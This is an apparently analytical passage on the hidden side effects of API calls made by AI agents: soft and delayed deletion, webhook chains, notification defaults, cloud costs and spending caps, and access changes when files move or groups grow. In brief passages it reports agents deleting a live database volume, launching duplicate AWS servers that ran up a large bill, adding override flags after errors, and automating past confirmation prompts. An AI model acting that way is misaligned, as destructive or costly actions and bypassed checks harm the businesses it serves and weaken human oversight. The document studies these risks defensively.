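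The flag is informative only if clients leave it out until they need it. A programmer who is tired of errors may put `force=true` in every request, and an agent that receives an error naming the flag may add it and retry. The server can count only the dependents it knows about, so if another company's software looks up C-204 every night, the check will miss it.

Some providers refuse the delete request and offer no override. Daytona, which runs code in isolated sandboxes, returns an error if the caller tries to delete a volume that a sandbox is using. According to its documentation, the caller must stop or delete the sandboxes first. This replaces a hidden cascade with separate calls that a reviewer can see, though an agent could still make them one by one. According to Orb's *Delete customer*, the billing company does not allow deletion of a customer with issued invoices, a restriction that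 is harder for a caller to get around.

### Soft and delayed deletion

In a soft deletion, the server marks an object as deleted and hides it but keeps the data. With delayed deletion, it erases the data after a set period unless someone cancels. Railway's version schedules the volume for deletion 48 hours later and emails the administrators. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended this to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. Within a week, the same `volumeDelete` request changed from irreversible to reversible.

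Customers may be unable to recover their data after a "soft" deletion. Orb calls its deletion of a customer soft but also irreversible, because the data becomes inaccessible through both its API and its dashboard. A delayed deletion can also leave little time to react. Chargebee's *Delete a customer* describes a deletion that the billing service schedules and then makes permanent after a few minutes.

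Even a 48-hour delay can be too short. A deletion made on Friday at 4 p.m. becomes final on Sunday at 4 p.m., before most offices reopen. The service that used the data also stops working during the delay, so a delay would have spared PocketOS the uncertainty about recovery but not necessarily the confusion at the rental counters. Some deletions should be final. A person who asks a company to erase their medical records doesn't want a hidden copy kept for months.

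A delay also covers only the operations to which the provider has applied it. In May 2026, after Railway's change, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a database volume. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it. Wiping empties a volume without removing it. Railway's *Backups* page still states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

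Delayed deletion can also confuse the caller. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon told Railway that its API kept returning `true` for `volumeDelete` while the volume stayed in the list. The deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour window, but the response didn't indicate this, so the customer kept trying. An agent in the same position might look for a more drastic way to remove the volume.

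### Deletion protection and separate copies

Deletion protection is a setting on an object that makes the server refuse every request to delete it until someone turns the setting off. Google's database service Cloud SQL has this setting. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion on Brian Lovin's site points out that the service can also keep a database's backups for some days after the database is deleted. Deletion protection guards well against a wrong identifier, but less well against an agent with a powerful token, which can turn the setting off with one call and delete the database with the next.

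Confirmation steps have the same weakness. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message. But an agent can look up the name and type it, so only the text message would stop it, and only if the agent cannot read messages sent to that phone. Another commenter in that discussion expected agents to "happily automate away" such prompts and argued for restricting permissions instead.

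Keeping backups separate from the original helps whatever the cause of the deletion. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes how its NetApp Volumes service stores backups independently of the volume, so a customer who loses the volume can restore them to a new one. This protects data up to the last backup, unless the same token can also delete the backups in a second call.

A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because Railway would have refused to delete a live volume regardless of what the agent guessed. It would not have helped antjanlaban, who was allowed to delete a live volume but picked the wrong one.

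## Which messages and automatic actions can a call set off?

A call that changes a record can also cause the service to email people about the change. Other programs may react by changing their own records, which can trigger more messages. Someone usually set up these messages and changes in advance, so they don't appear in the request.

### From a status change to a delivery van

Suppose an AI agent is tidying up a business's old sales records. One deal with customer C-204 still has the status "open", although the file contains a signed contract. The agent corrects it:

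```
PATCH /v1/deals/D-31
{"status": "won"}
```

This is what could follow:

1. The sales service changes the status and creates an event, which is a short record that deal D-31 is now won.
2. The service checks its list of subscribers to such events. The accounting system is on the list, so the service sends it a webhook, and the accounting system issues an invoice.
3. A rule in the accounting system emails every new invoice to the customer.
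4. Another rule there sends a webhook to a delivery firm for every new invoice, and the firm's software books a van.

The contract was two years old, and C-204 had received and paid for the goods long ago. The customer gets a second invoice and a second delivery, although every system worked as the business had configured it. The agent got its success response after step 1, because services usually send webhooks in the background and don't wait for the recipients to act on them.

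A sales manager who has since left might have set up the webhook, and a bookkeeper might have added the two rules later. The function F stops at the first webhook, so the invoice, the email and the van all count as reactions.

On GitLab, which hosts software projects, events such as pushing code, commenting on an issue or proposing a change can trigger webhooks. A webhook might lead to a message in a team's chat or start a script that deploys a new version of an application. Group webhooks cover every project in a group and its subgroups, so a reviewer who checked only the settings of the project named in the call would miss them. If a project and its group have identical webhooks, both run.

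A chain can also run entirely inside one system. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, software that large organisations use to manage equipment and support requests. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, who then has more than three pieces. A workflow reacts by lowering the employee's security clearance by one level. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance, but the agent sees only that its assignments succeeded.

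The researchers designed that chain as a trap, so it doesn't show how often such chains occur. In a more ordinary example from their appendix, updating a support incident produced 88 recorded changes across four tables. Most of these look like bookkeeping, such as measurements of response times, and probably don't matter. But a reviewer looking for a harmful change would have to read through them.

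### When leaving an argument out means "notify everyone"

Many services let the caller choose whether to notify people, and apply a default if the request leaves the choice out. The defaults differ, even within one company:

| Call | If the request leaves the choice out | Can the caller turn the messages off? |
|---|---|---|
| Create an event through Google Calendar's ordinary API | No notifications, but some emails may still go out | Mostly |
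| Create an event through Google Calendar's MCP tool | Google emails every attendee | Yes |
| Share a Google Drive file with a user or group | Google emails them | Yes, except in a transfer of ownership |
| Comment on a GitHub issue | GitHub notifies people | No |

In the ordinary Calendar API, the argument is `sendUpdates`, which accepts `all`, `externalOnly` (only guests who don't use Google Calendar) and `none`. Google's reference page, *Events*, gives the default as `false`, which isn't one of the three. `false` appears to be left over from an older true-or-false argument and presumably means `none`. The page also warns that "some emails might still be sent".

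An announcement by Google (2018) may explain the warning. Some outside calendar systems updated an event only when they received an email, so their users could see an outdated time or place. Google therefore decided to always email people who don't use Google Calendar when someone creates, changes or deletes an event. The "don't send" choice in the Calendar app would apply only to guests who use Google Calendar. According to Google's release notes from the same month, the API's new argument could suppress notifications completely, for example while moving a calendar to a new system. The current reference page is worded more cautiously than those notes.

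Turning the emails off also has a hidden side effect. Google warns in *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, that with `none`, events may not reach external calendars or may be "lost altogether for some users". A reviewer who insisted on `none` to avoid bothering anyone could leave a guest unaware of the meeting.

Google's MCP tool for the same action has the opposite default. Here is a shortened call to it:

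```
create_event
{"summary": "Redundancy consultation",
 "startTime": "2026-12-14T10:00:00",
 "endTime": "2026-12-14T11:00:00",
 "attendees": [{"email": "ana@example.com"},
               {"email": "ben@example.com"}]}
```

The call doesn't mention email, but it omits `notificationLevel`, which defaults to `ALL` according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. Ana and Ben therefore both get an email, even if nobody thought about notifications. If a manager had asked the agent to tentatively schedule the meeting before anyone was told, the agent would have needed to add `"notificationLevel": "NONE"`.

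A developer who moves an agent from the ordinary API to the MCP tool could start sending invitations without changing anything else about the calls. More developers will soon make that move. The MCP server became generally available in November 2026, and from February 2027 Google will require external AI agents that get data from its Workspace services to use its MCP servers or its command-line tool. The server can request the user's approval through a form, but Google also provides a separate endpoint for hosts that can't show one.

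Drive also sends a notification email when a call creates a permission, unless the caller sets `sendNotificationEmail` to false. According to Google's *Method* page on creating permissions, this argument must stay true when a file changes owner. To transfer a file, the caller must include `transferOwnership`, which Google requires "as an acknowledgement of the side effect", but Google does not require a similar acknowledgement of the email.

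A tool built on an API may leave out such an argument. Redwolf Sports Media (2024) asked on the forum of Zapier, a service that connects other companies' applications, how to share Drive folders without notifying anyone. A Zapier employee replied that there was no such option because of a limitation in Google's API. Since Google's reference page lists the argument, the limitation seems more likely to have been in Zapier's connector. An agent using the connector couldn't have shared a folder without sending a notification.

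For some calls, the provider doesn't let the caller choose whether to send notifications. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments* says that creating a comment "triggers notifications". The request body has one field, for the text of the comment, so the caller can neither see the recipients nor turn the notifications off. A reviewer who looks up the endpoint will find this notice but not the number of recipients, which may be one on a quiet project or thousands on a popular one.

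### Builds, deployments and endless loops

On code-hosting services, a small edit can start automatic steps that build, test or deploy a program (put it into use). GitHub calls a set of these steps a workflow. The project's developers describe each workflow in a file, including the events that start it. If that file contains `on: push` and the steps end by deploying the project's website, an agent that pushes a one-word spelling correction also publishes a new version of the site.

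A single action can start a workflow more than once. In an example from GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, a workflow starts whenever someone opens or labels an issue. Opening one issue with two labels starts it three times, once for the issue and once for each label. Comments can start workflows too. GitHub treats creating, editing and deleting a comment as separate events, so deleting a comment may set off more activity than posting it did.

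The size of a request can also affect what it sets off. By default, GitLab triggers no push webhooks if a single push changes more than three branches or tags (a branch is a separate line of work, and a tag marks a particular version). An agent that split a push of six branches into two pushes of three, perhaps to be careful, could set off webhooks that the single push would not have.

A reviewer with access to the project can read its workflow files before approving a push, but rules in a sales or accounting system may be visible only to that system's administrators.

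Automatic actions can also trigger themselves. Suppose a workflow adds a label to every issue whose labels change. Adding the label is itself a change, so the workflow starts again. GitHub prevents most such loops. When a workflow acts with `GITHUB_TOKEN`, its built-in access token, the resulting events usually don't start new workflows. One exception is that opening or updating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) creates new runs, but they wait until someone with write access approves them.

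The protection doesn't apply to personal access tokens. GitHub's documentation shows the same command adding the label `triage` with each kind of token. The command starts no workflows when it uses `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but with a personal token it starts every workflow that runs when a label is added. An AI agent that uses its user's personal token would also start those workflows, and a reviewer who sees only the endpoint and arguments can't tell which token the call uses.

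Other providers count the steps in a chain. GitLab, for example, blocks webhooks that trigger themselves and allows at most 100 requests in a series of webhooks that trigger other webhooks. It also ignores mail from auto-responders, because an out-of-office reply to a notification could otherwise become a new comment and trigger another notification.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar limit for Lambda, a service that runs a customer's code when a chosen event occurs. AWS stops a function after about 16 runs in one chain, according to its *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*. It can't detect a loop that passes through certain other services, including Amazon's database DynamoDB, and its warning email can take up to three and a half hours to arrive. These limits protect servers better than they protect people, because a function that emailed a customer on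 every run would send about 16 emails before AWS stopped it.

Loop protection and rate limits don't always stop webhooks from setting each other off. GitLab's *Enhance webhook recursion protection for CI events to prevent resource exhaustion* describes a large customer whose live system went down because of such a loop, although GitLab already had both protections. The webhooks reacted both to pipelines, which are series of automatic jobs, and to the individual jobs. With that setup, the number of pipelines can grow very quickly. If every pipeline had five jobs and each job's webhook started another pipeline, one pipeline would lead to 5, then 25, then 125.

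### What messages do to third parties

These messages often go to third parties, who neither sent the call nor run the service. The mildest harm is a useless email. In June 2026 the Canadian financial company Wealthsimple emailed some of its users to say they had won cash prizes when they had not. The company blamed a "technical error" (Raaj, 2026, *Cash prize emails sent out due to 'error,' says Canadian tech company*).

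A message can also disclose private information, either in its text or through its list of recipients. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) describes Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach. The company, a food retailer, sent marketing emails in batches of 1,000 customers and exposed more than 95,000 email addresses because of a bad AI prompt. Bulk emails usually leak addresses when the sender puts everyone in a visible field instead of the hidden "Bcc" field. If that happened here, each customer's address could have reached 999 other customers.

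An email error at National Australia Bank revealed layoffs before the bank had meant to announce them (Information Age, *NAB apologises after email error reveals layoffs early*, 2026). A union said this hurt workers.

All three companies made mistakes, and their messages were not hidden side effects in the strict sense. But a notification that works as designed can do similar harm. Ana and Ben would learn of the invented "Redundancy consultation" from a calendar email before their manager had spoken to them. By default, the ordinary Calendar API also lets guests see one another and invite other people. Ana and Ben could therefore each learn that the other was on the list, and anyone they invited would gain access to the event.

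The most serious consequences may come from people who believe the message. C-204's accounts department might pay the second invoice, and somebody might take a morning off to receive the van. The business can send a correction, but people may have already read the first email. A correction to everyone is also another mass email, and is just as likely to go to the wrong list.

### Which recipients can a provider list in advance?

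A provider could work out some of the recipients before a call runs. Google has the guest list of a calendar event, so it could show a reviewer that the proposed call will email two people, one of them outside the company. GitHub could count the people a comment would notify, although the number might change a minute later.

Recipients are harder to count when a guest is a mailing list. The address `staff@example.com` looks like one guest, but the email may reach three thousand people. The calendar's provider can count the members if it also runs the list, but if another organisation runs it, the provider may not even know that the address is a list. Recipients can also forward their mail automatically to an assistant or a support system, and the sender cannot see this.

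With a webhook, the provider knows the address it will contact and the data it will send, but not what the receiving system will do. A preview of the change to deal D-31 could still help if it showed that the accounting system would receive a webhook. A reviewer might then ask what that system does with a newly won deal and discover the invoice.

The sales service couldn't list the customer's email or the van booking, because the rules that trigger them are in the accounting system, and only the delivery firm knows when its software books a van. The list would also omit programs that regularly check the sales records without subscribing to anything. The business that owns the accounts can best trace the whole chain, but somebody there has to remember how the systems are connected.

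## What can a call cost, and why is the price not in the request?

Many providers charge for API calls, usually by multiplying a unit price by a quantity, and the request often contains neither. The unit price can depend on the region, the contract and what the account has already used that month. The quantity can depend on the size of a table or how long a server stays on. A search that changes no data can therefore cost more than a deletion.

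### Five ways to charge

| The provider charges | Example | What the request leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Per request | Storing a file | The unit price, and sometimes who pays it |
| By volume of data | Searching a table | The size of the table |
| By the hour, until someone switches it off | Creating a server | How long it will run, and the contract price |
| Per seat | Adding a user | How many paid seats are still free |
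| A penalty for leaving early | Deleting archived files | The age of the files and the minimum term |

Calls to AI models usually belong in the second row, because providers charge for the amount of input and output text. The caller knows how long the question is, but not how long the answer will be or how many further steps an agent will take to reach it. Nambi (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud, warned that a five-word prompt can set off complex operations and incur a significant cost.

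Charges per seat depend on the contract. Here is a request to the invented provider from the earlier examples:

```
POST /v1/users
{"email": "dana@example.com"}
```

Suppose the business has a yearly contract for 50 seats at $30 a month each. If 49 people have accounts, adding Dana costs nothing. If all 50 seats are taken and the contract has eight months left, adding her costs 8 × $30 = $240.

Archive storage is cheap partly because the customer agrees to pay for a minimum term. If a provider charges $2 a month per tebibyte with a six-month minimum, a customer who deletes 50 tebibytes after one month still owes for the other five, or 50 × $2 × 5 = $500. An agent that deleted the archives to save money would lose the data and save nothing until the term ended.

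### Ten rows from a large table

BigQuery is Google's service for searching very large tables. An agent that wants to see what a table looks like might send this query, which asks for every column but only ten rows:

```
SELECT * FROM shop.orders LIMIT 10
```

By default, Google charges for the data a query reads, however little it returns. The list price in Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* is $6.25 per tebibyte (1,024 gibibytes), and the first tebibyte each month is free. If the table holds 20 tebibytes and the account has used up its free allowance, the ten rows cost

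**20 × $6.25 = $125**

In a test account where `shop.orders` holds one gibibyte, the same query costs about six-tenths of a cent. `LIMIT 10` does not change either price, because BigQuery reads the selected columns in full before it returns ten rows. Clustered tables, which keep similar rows together, are an exception. According to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, BigQuery can stop reading them once it has enough rows.

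Other account details change the price too. A company that has reserved computing capacity pays for that capacity instead of the data, so the query might add nothing to its bill. The price can also vary by region. In an earlier price list, Google Cloud charged $7.82 per tebibyte in North Virginia and $10.55 in Sydney to search data held in Amazon's cloud.

BigQuery doesn't charge for a query that fails or one it can answer from its cache of earlier results. But an agent exploring a table tends to vary its queries, and twelve slightly different ones that each read the whole table would cost $1,500. The agent could have seen a sample of rows for free through a separate call, `tabledata.list`, and used a dry run to find out how much data the query would read.

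Editing the table can cost money as well. Google lowers the storage price of a table that nobody has modified for 90 days, and returns it to the full price after any change to the data. Suppose an agent corrects one misspelled name in the 20-tebibyte table, which is old and not divided into partitions. At list prices the difference is $0.000009589 per gibibyte per hour, for at least 90 days:

**20,480 GiB × $0.000009589 × 2,160 hours ≈ $424**

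Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether smaller changes end the discount. The cost guide lists editing a table's description or labels among the actions that might end it, while the price list includes updating a table's settings among those that don't.

### One request that charges for a month

A company that wants to stop paying by the tebibyte can reserve slots, which are BigQuery's units of computing power. In shortened form, the request looks like this:

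```
POST /v1/projects/shop/locations/us/reservations?reservationId=fast
{"edition": "ENTERPRISE", "slotCapacity": 100}
```

The list price is $0.06 per slot per hour, and an average month has 730 hours. If nobody cancels the reservation, a month costs

**100 × $0.06 × 730 = $4,380**

Google charges for a reservation by the second, with a one-minute minimum, so somebody who notices the mistake and ends it after five minutes pays 50 cents. The request is the same however long the reservation lasts. A reviewer could look up the size of a table before approving a query, but can't look up how long a reservation will last. The best substitute is a planned end date and a person or program responsible for keeping to it.

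Renting a server is similar. AWS's *EC2 SUSE Pricing*, a price list for its Chinese regions, gives 10.97551 yuan an hour for a server of type `m8g.8xlarge` in Ningxia. A month costs 8,012 yuan, or about $1,145 at seven yuan to the dollar, even if the server does no work. The request includes the type, but few people outside the field would recognise `m8g.8xlarge` as a machine with 32 virtual processors.

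The contract can change the price more than the region does. Holori's *AWS m8idn.12xlarge Price*, a page from an independent price calculator, lists a large server at $4.58 an hour without a contract and $1.78 with a three-year commitment. A business with an unused commitment of this kind could start the server at no extra cost.

### A bill for strangers' requests

The caller doesn't always pay for a request. Customers of S3, AWS's file storage service, keep their files in containers called buckets. In *AWS patches S3 storage flaw that racked up huge bill for customer*, Fitzmaurice describes a private bucket that the software engineer Maciej Pocwierz created for a test in 2024. Two days later, Pocwierz found a bill of more than $1,300 and a record of nearly 100 million requests to store files, all in a single day.

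The requests came from other people's copies of a popular open-source tool. All S3 customers share one set of bucket names, and Pocwierz had happened to choose one that the tool used as a placeholder in its default settings. Every copy that still had those settings tried to save its backups in his bucket, according to The Stack's *An attacker could run you up a huge AWS bill*. S3 refused the requests but still charged him for them.

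Willison (2024) gave the price as $5 per million requests of this kind, refused or not. At that rate, 100 million requests cost $500, and neither Willison nor Fitzmaurice explains the other $800. Willison pointed out that anyone who knew a bucket's name could run up its owner's bill on purpose. S3's "requester pays" setting, which makes callers pay for their own requests, didn't apply to refused ones.

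AWS first told Pocwierz that this was expected behaviour and cancelled his bill as an exception. After his blog post spread, the company agreed that customers shouldn't pay for unauthorised requests they hadn't initiated. It announced a new policy on 13 May 2024 and finished applying it that August, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024). The owner now pays nothing when S3 denies access to a caller from outside the owner's account or organisation.

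The bucket owner still pays for some failed requests. AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses* lists the errors that are free, and a request for a file that doesn't exist is not among them. Refused requests from inside the owner's organisation are also charged, so an agent that kept trying to access a forbidden bucket would cost the organisation money, though only about $5 for a million attempts.

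BigQuery does the opposite for shared data and charges whoever runs the query rather than the data's owner. A reviewer needs to know which rule applies. Someone approving that backup tool's installation would have seen the bucket's name, but no sign that it belonged to a stranger who would pay for every attempt.

### Large bills from AI agents

In May 2026 somebody gave an AI agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) retells the case from an account by Lan Tian, a network engineer. The agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment. It listed everything to create in a file called a template, then applied the template several times, and AWS created another set each time.

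The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the same work.

Five servers at Holori's price of $4.58 an hour would cost about $550 a day, and that price is for a type with faster networking than the agent chose. Most of the bill therefore probably came from the duplicates and the other equipment. A knowledgeable reviewer who saw only the first request could have objected to the size of the servers, but would have needed to know that the first set was already running to object to the second.

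Bills can also grow slowly. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* describes internal Amazon figures first reported by the Financial Times. Amazon used Claude to match author records with products in its shop. The job cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, which implies a budget of around $190,000. Nobody noticed for five months, and the project failed. A financial auditing tool went over budget by about $541,000 and a delivery system by $134,000. Amazon replied that a few isolated examples didn't reflect how its teams work.

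The Next Web attributes the overspending to the choice of an expensive model and a lack of cost controls. It doesn't show that an agent chose to make the calls, so the case is better evidence about slow detection than about agents' judgment. InfoQ's other example, a $14,000 bill in one day, involved attackers who had stolen the account's access keys, so it isn't evidence about agents' judgment either.

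### Why warnings come late

In cloud billing, a budget often only triggers an email from the provider when spending passes an amount the customer chose. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) describes an email that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and charges that continue until someone reads it on Monday.

The email may itself be late. AWS's billing data can lag actual use by up to 24 hours, and its budgets rely on that data. If spending continues at a steady rate, the overshoot is roughly

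**overshoot = spending per hour × hours until someone stops it**

The DN42 bill comes to about $272 an hour if spread evenly over a day. At that rate, the agent would have used up a $100 budget in 22 minutes, but a warning based on day-old data would have come after another $6,500 of spending.

AWS also has a service that looks for unusual spending without a fixed threshold, but AWS warns that it too can take up to 24 hours to detect a problem. The service didn't cover other companies' models on Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, until August 2026, when AWS added them, including Claude (AWS, 2026).

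The final price is delayed partly because discounts and credits take time to apply. For its newer spending caps, Google estimates costs faster by using list prices. Final costs still usually take about a day to appear, and sometimes longer.

An AWS customer can react sooner by monitoring actions instead of charges. AWS logs the creation of a server within minutes, long before the cost appears in its billing data. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends an alert whenever someone starts a large server and a rule that prevents agents' accounts from starting one. That rule would have blocked the DN42 agent's first request, but it would not necessarily prevent an agent from starting a hundred small servers.

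### Caps, quotas and prepaid credit

Willison, whom Heaton quotes, argued in October 2026 that hard spending caps should be the default for almost everything, because coding assistants make it easy to start software that calls paid services and easy to miss what it does. The large cloud providers had only recently begun to offer such caps more widely. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reported that Google introduced the first monthly dollar limits for its Gemini models that March, seven months after a billing bug produced false charges of more than $70,000 for some developers. Google extended its caps to other services in July, and AWS announced its own in September.

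| Control | At the limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | The provider sends an email | Spending continues |
| Limit on one BigQuery query | The query fails without charge | Many smaller queries can add up |
| Daily BigQuery quota | Further queries fail until the quota resets | Useful queries fail too |
| Google spend cap | Google pauses one service in one project | Late data allows an overshoot, and rented servers keep charging |
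| AWS spend limit | AWS stops everything in the project | Live services stop |
| Prepaid credit | The provider refuses further calls | Automatic top-ups can remove the limit |

If the caller sets BigQuery's per-query limit, `maximumBytesBilled`, to one tebibyte, the query on the 20-tebibyte table fails before it costs anything. For a clustered table, the estimate is a maximum, so BigQuery may reject a query that would have been cheap. Google's own data agent can apply the limit automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Manage costs*. But twenty queries that read one tebibyte each would pass and cost the same $125, so an agent also needs a daily quota.

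AWS offers a similar check for rented quantum computers, comparing each new task with the customer's remaining allowance. Such a check is only as reliable as its cost estimate. Cost is easy to estimate for a task with a fixed price, but hard for a server that could run for an hour or a year.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that its caps don't take effect instantly and that customers must pay any excess. Google also completes requests already in progress, and it advises customers to set the cap slightly below what they can afford. A free AWS tool leaves a similar margin by starting to shut things down at 90% of the budget. Google's caps cover only four services, two for AI models and two for running customers' code, so they would not have stopped the $4,380 reservation.

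With prepaid credit, the customer pays in advance and the provider deducts each charge from the balance. Someone who puts in $50 can lose no more than about $50 if the provider updates the balance quickly and automatic top-ups are off. Prepaid credit suits an experiment better than a shop, which would stop working when the balance ran out.

### When a cap stops a live service

A hard spending cap can turn a small cost into a large disruption. Suppose an online shop runs its website and an agent's experiments in the same AWS project, with a limit of $500 a month. The website normally costs $400 a month. The agent starts a server that costs $5 an hour, and when the project reaches its limit 20 hours later, AWS stops all the project's resources, including the website. The agent asked only for a new server, so the shutdown is a hidden side effect of the cap.

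AWS says its limits are meant mainly for experiments and learning, and suit live services only if a brief pause is acceptable. AWS preserves the data at first but deletes it permanently if the customer does nothing for 90 days. An optional control "pauses" the most expensive resources about four days before the project would reach its limit. AWS pauses a server by saving copies of its disks and terminating it. If a custom AI model is running on reserved capacity, AWS deletes its weights, the numbers set by training, and the customer has to train it again.

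Another optional control pauses servers that look idle. By one test, a server counts as idle if its processor has stayed below 5% of capacity for 14 days with almost no network traffic. An emergency standby server could meet that test.

Google's narrower caps pause one service and delete nothing, but that service may be the AI model that answers the shop's customers. After someone lifts the cap, the service can take up to an hour to recover. The cap stays off for the rest of the month unless someone raises the amount, so an agent still stuck in a loop could keep spending.

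Some customers would rather pay an unexpected bill than have their service interrupted. When Google announced compulsory spending caps for Gemini from April 2026, Donald, a customer on its developer forum, objected to the warning about service disruption and asked why Google couldn't "just charge us and let us pay". A shop that earns $10,000 an hour would lose much less from an unexpected $500 charge than from an hour offline. A student running an experiment would probably prefer the cap.

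A business can put the agent's experiments in one project with a hard spending cap and keep the live shop in another, with alerts and someone on call to answer them. This works only if the agent's access key cannot create anything in the live project.

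## How can a routine request change who has access?

An access key limits an agent only while the permissions behind it stay the same, and many ordinary calls change permissions without showing this in the request. Moving a document to another folder can let a whole company read it, and adding a colleague to a group can give them access to a customer database.

### Working out effective access

A person can get access to a file in several ways. A direct grant names them on the file itself. An inherited grant comes from a folder or project that contains the file. A group grant covers everyone in a group, including the members of any groups nested inside it. Some systems also have denials, which override grants. Effective access is what a person or program can in fact reach once the server has combined all these rules:

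**effective access = (direct grants ∪ inherited grants ∪ group grants) − denials**

The symbol ∪ means that someone who appears in several lists counts only once.

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a business's files at the invented provider from the earlier examples. A salary plan, F-88, is in a private folder, and only Ana, Ben and an outside lawyer can read it. The agent moves it to the folder for planning documents:

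```
PATCH /v1/files/F-88
{"folder": "P-12"}
```

The staff group can read P-12. The group contains three smaller groups: 90 office workers (including Ana and Ben), 115 warehouse workers and 32 drivers. Two outside auditors can also read P-12 because they have access to the folder above it.

| Source of access to F-88 after the move | People | Not yet counted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grants on the file | 3 | 3 |
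| The staff group's grant on P-12 | 237 | 235 |
| The auditors' grant on the folder above | 2 | 2 |
| Denials | 0 | 0 |
| **Effective access** | | **240** |

The request contains only a file identifier and a folder identifier, but it increased the number of people who can read the file from 3 to 240. Even a reviewer who looked up P-12 might see a single entry for the staff group and have to find its 237 members in the company's directory. If a rule denied the 32 drivers access to the folder, 208 people would be able to read the file.

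Large cloud providers add further layers of policy. Google Cloud combines allow policies, deny policies and boundary policies, which limit what a person can reach regardless of what access they have been granted. Its Policy Troubleshooter checks whether these policies together give one person one permission on one resource. This works well for explaining one employee's access, but checking 400 employees would take 400 separate queries.

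### What a move does to a file's readers

Google Drive would treat F-88 much like the invented provider. According to Google's *Moving content from Drive shared folders*, a moved file loses the permissions it inherited from its old folder, inherits those of the new one and keeps any permissions granted directly on the file. Google's *Создание и заполнение папок*, the Russian edition of its developer guide to folders, shows that the call, `files.update`, takes the file's identifier, the new folder as `addParents` and the old one as `removeParents`.

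Microsoft describes moving a file in OneDrive and SharePoint, its file services, as "a special case of the Update method". The same request can also rename the file. The sample response gives the file's identifier, name and new location, but not who can read it.

Other systems follow different rules. *Understanding SharePoint File Move Permissions Behavior*, a practitioner's account of tests in October 2025, found that the result depended on whether the file stayed on the same SharePoint site and how many files moved together. QNAP's *Why don't files inherit the destination folder's permissions when moved* explains that a file on its storage devices keeps its old permissions. Applied to F-88, these rules would give:

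| System and kind of move | Permissions after the move | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive, between ordinary folders | Direct grants and the new folder's | 240 |
| SharePoint, within one site | The file's own | 3 |
| SharePoint, several files to another site | The new location's only | 239 |
| QNAP device, between folders | The file's own | 3 |

In the third row, the lawyer loses access and 237 other people gain it. The SharePoint tests used the web interface, so an API call might behave differently. The figures also exclude administrators. ShareGate, which makes migration software, warns that the owners of a Microsoft 365 group automatically become administrators of the group's site and can access everything on it, including items with custom permissions.

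SharePoint keeps separate permissions for F-88 because someone had shared the file individually. By default, a SharePoint file inherits its permissions from the library that contains it. Microsoft explains that when a user shares one file, SharePoint breaks that inheritance, copies the existing permissions to the file and adds the new person. Later changes to the library's permissions don't reach the file. But Microsoft also warns on the same page that removing a person from the library removes them from items with broken inheritance, and that nobody can restore those permissions. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so a reviewer would do best to check the permissions on the file itself.

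Warnings about moving files tend to concern lost access. Google Drive shows one before a person moves a file out of a shared folder, which Google says is meant to stop people from accidentally cutting off their colleagues. The College of St. Scholastica's *Transfer or Move Google Drive Content* describes a move into a shared drive, a storage area that belongs to a team. The file's existing readers keep their access and all the drive's members gain it, but the warning reads "Some people may lose access". An agent that uses the API bypasses this warning, as it does other confirmations on web pages.

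Moving a folder into a shared drive can also expose files that its owner had hidden from some of the folder's readers. Google's *How file access works in shared drives* says that only people with Manager access to both places can do this. That rule prevents most employees from making the move, but an agent working for someone with Manager access may have the same access.

### When the provider changes the rules

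Until 22 September 2025, Google Drive users could share a folder with many people and then hide one file inside it from some of them (Google, *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions*, 2025). Now, anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything inside it (Google, *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*). The one exception is a folder with "limited access", which only people added to it directly can open. Others can still see its name, so a name like "Warehouse closure" would reveal information to them.

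Google (2025) had announced in February that it would enforce the new rules a year later on every program that used the API. An administrator described one consequence in *Drive Inheritance*, a post on Google Groups. All staff could see a top-level folder, and a script removed their access to the files inside so that only the right people could read each one. Judging by the names in the script, the files were special-education plans for pupils. After the update, the command that removed access failed with an error.

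If a script like this puts each file in the folder and then removes access, the first call still succeeds and the new file stays open to all staff. In terms of the function F, the first request is the same as before and only the server code has changed. Files that people had already hidden were safer because Google automatically converted them to limited access, as the University of Michigan's *Migration update for legacy restricted access files in Google Drive* explains.

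### Groups and roles

Adding someone to a group gives them everything the group can reach:

```
POST /v1/groups/event-helpers/members
{"email": "dana@example.com"}
```

Suppose the business created `event-helpers` to organise a trade fair, and somebody later gave the group access to 6,000 customer contracts so that its members could write invitations. A call that adds Dana to the group to help carry chairs also lets Dana read every contract. Granting access to groups is useful because new employees get the right files by joining the right group. But to review the call properly, someone would have to find every place that uses the group, and some of those may be in other companies' systems.

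A role is a named set of permissions, and programs can have roles too. Suppose an agent builds a small web service that displays sales totals and attaches an existing role that can read all customer records:

```
POST /v1/services
{"name": "sales-totals", "role": "report-builder"}
```

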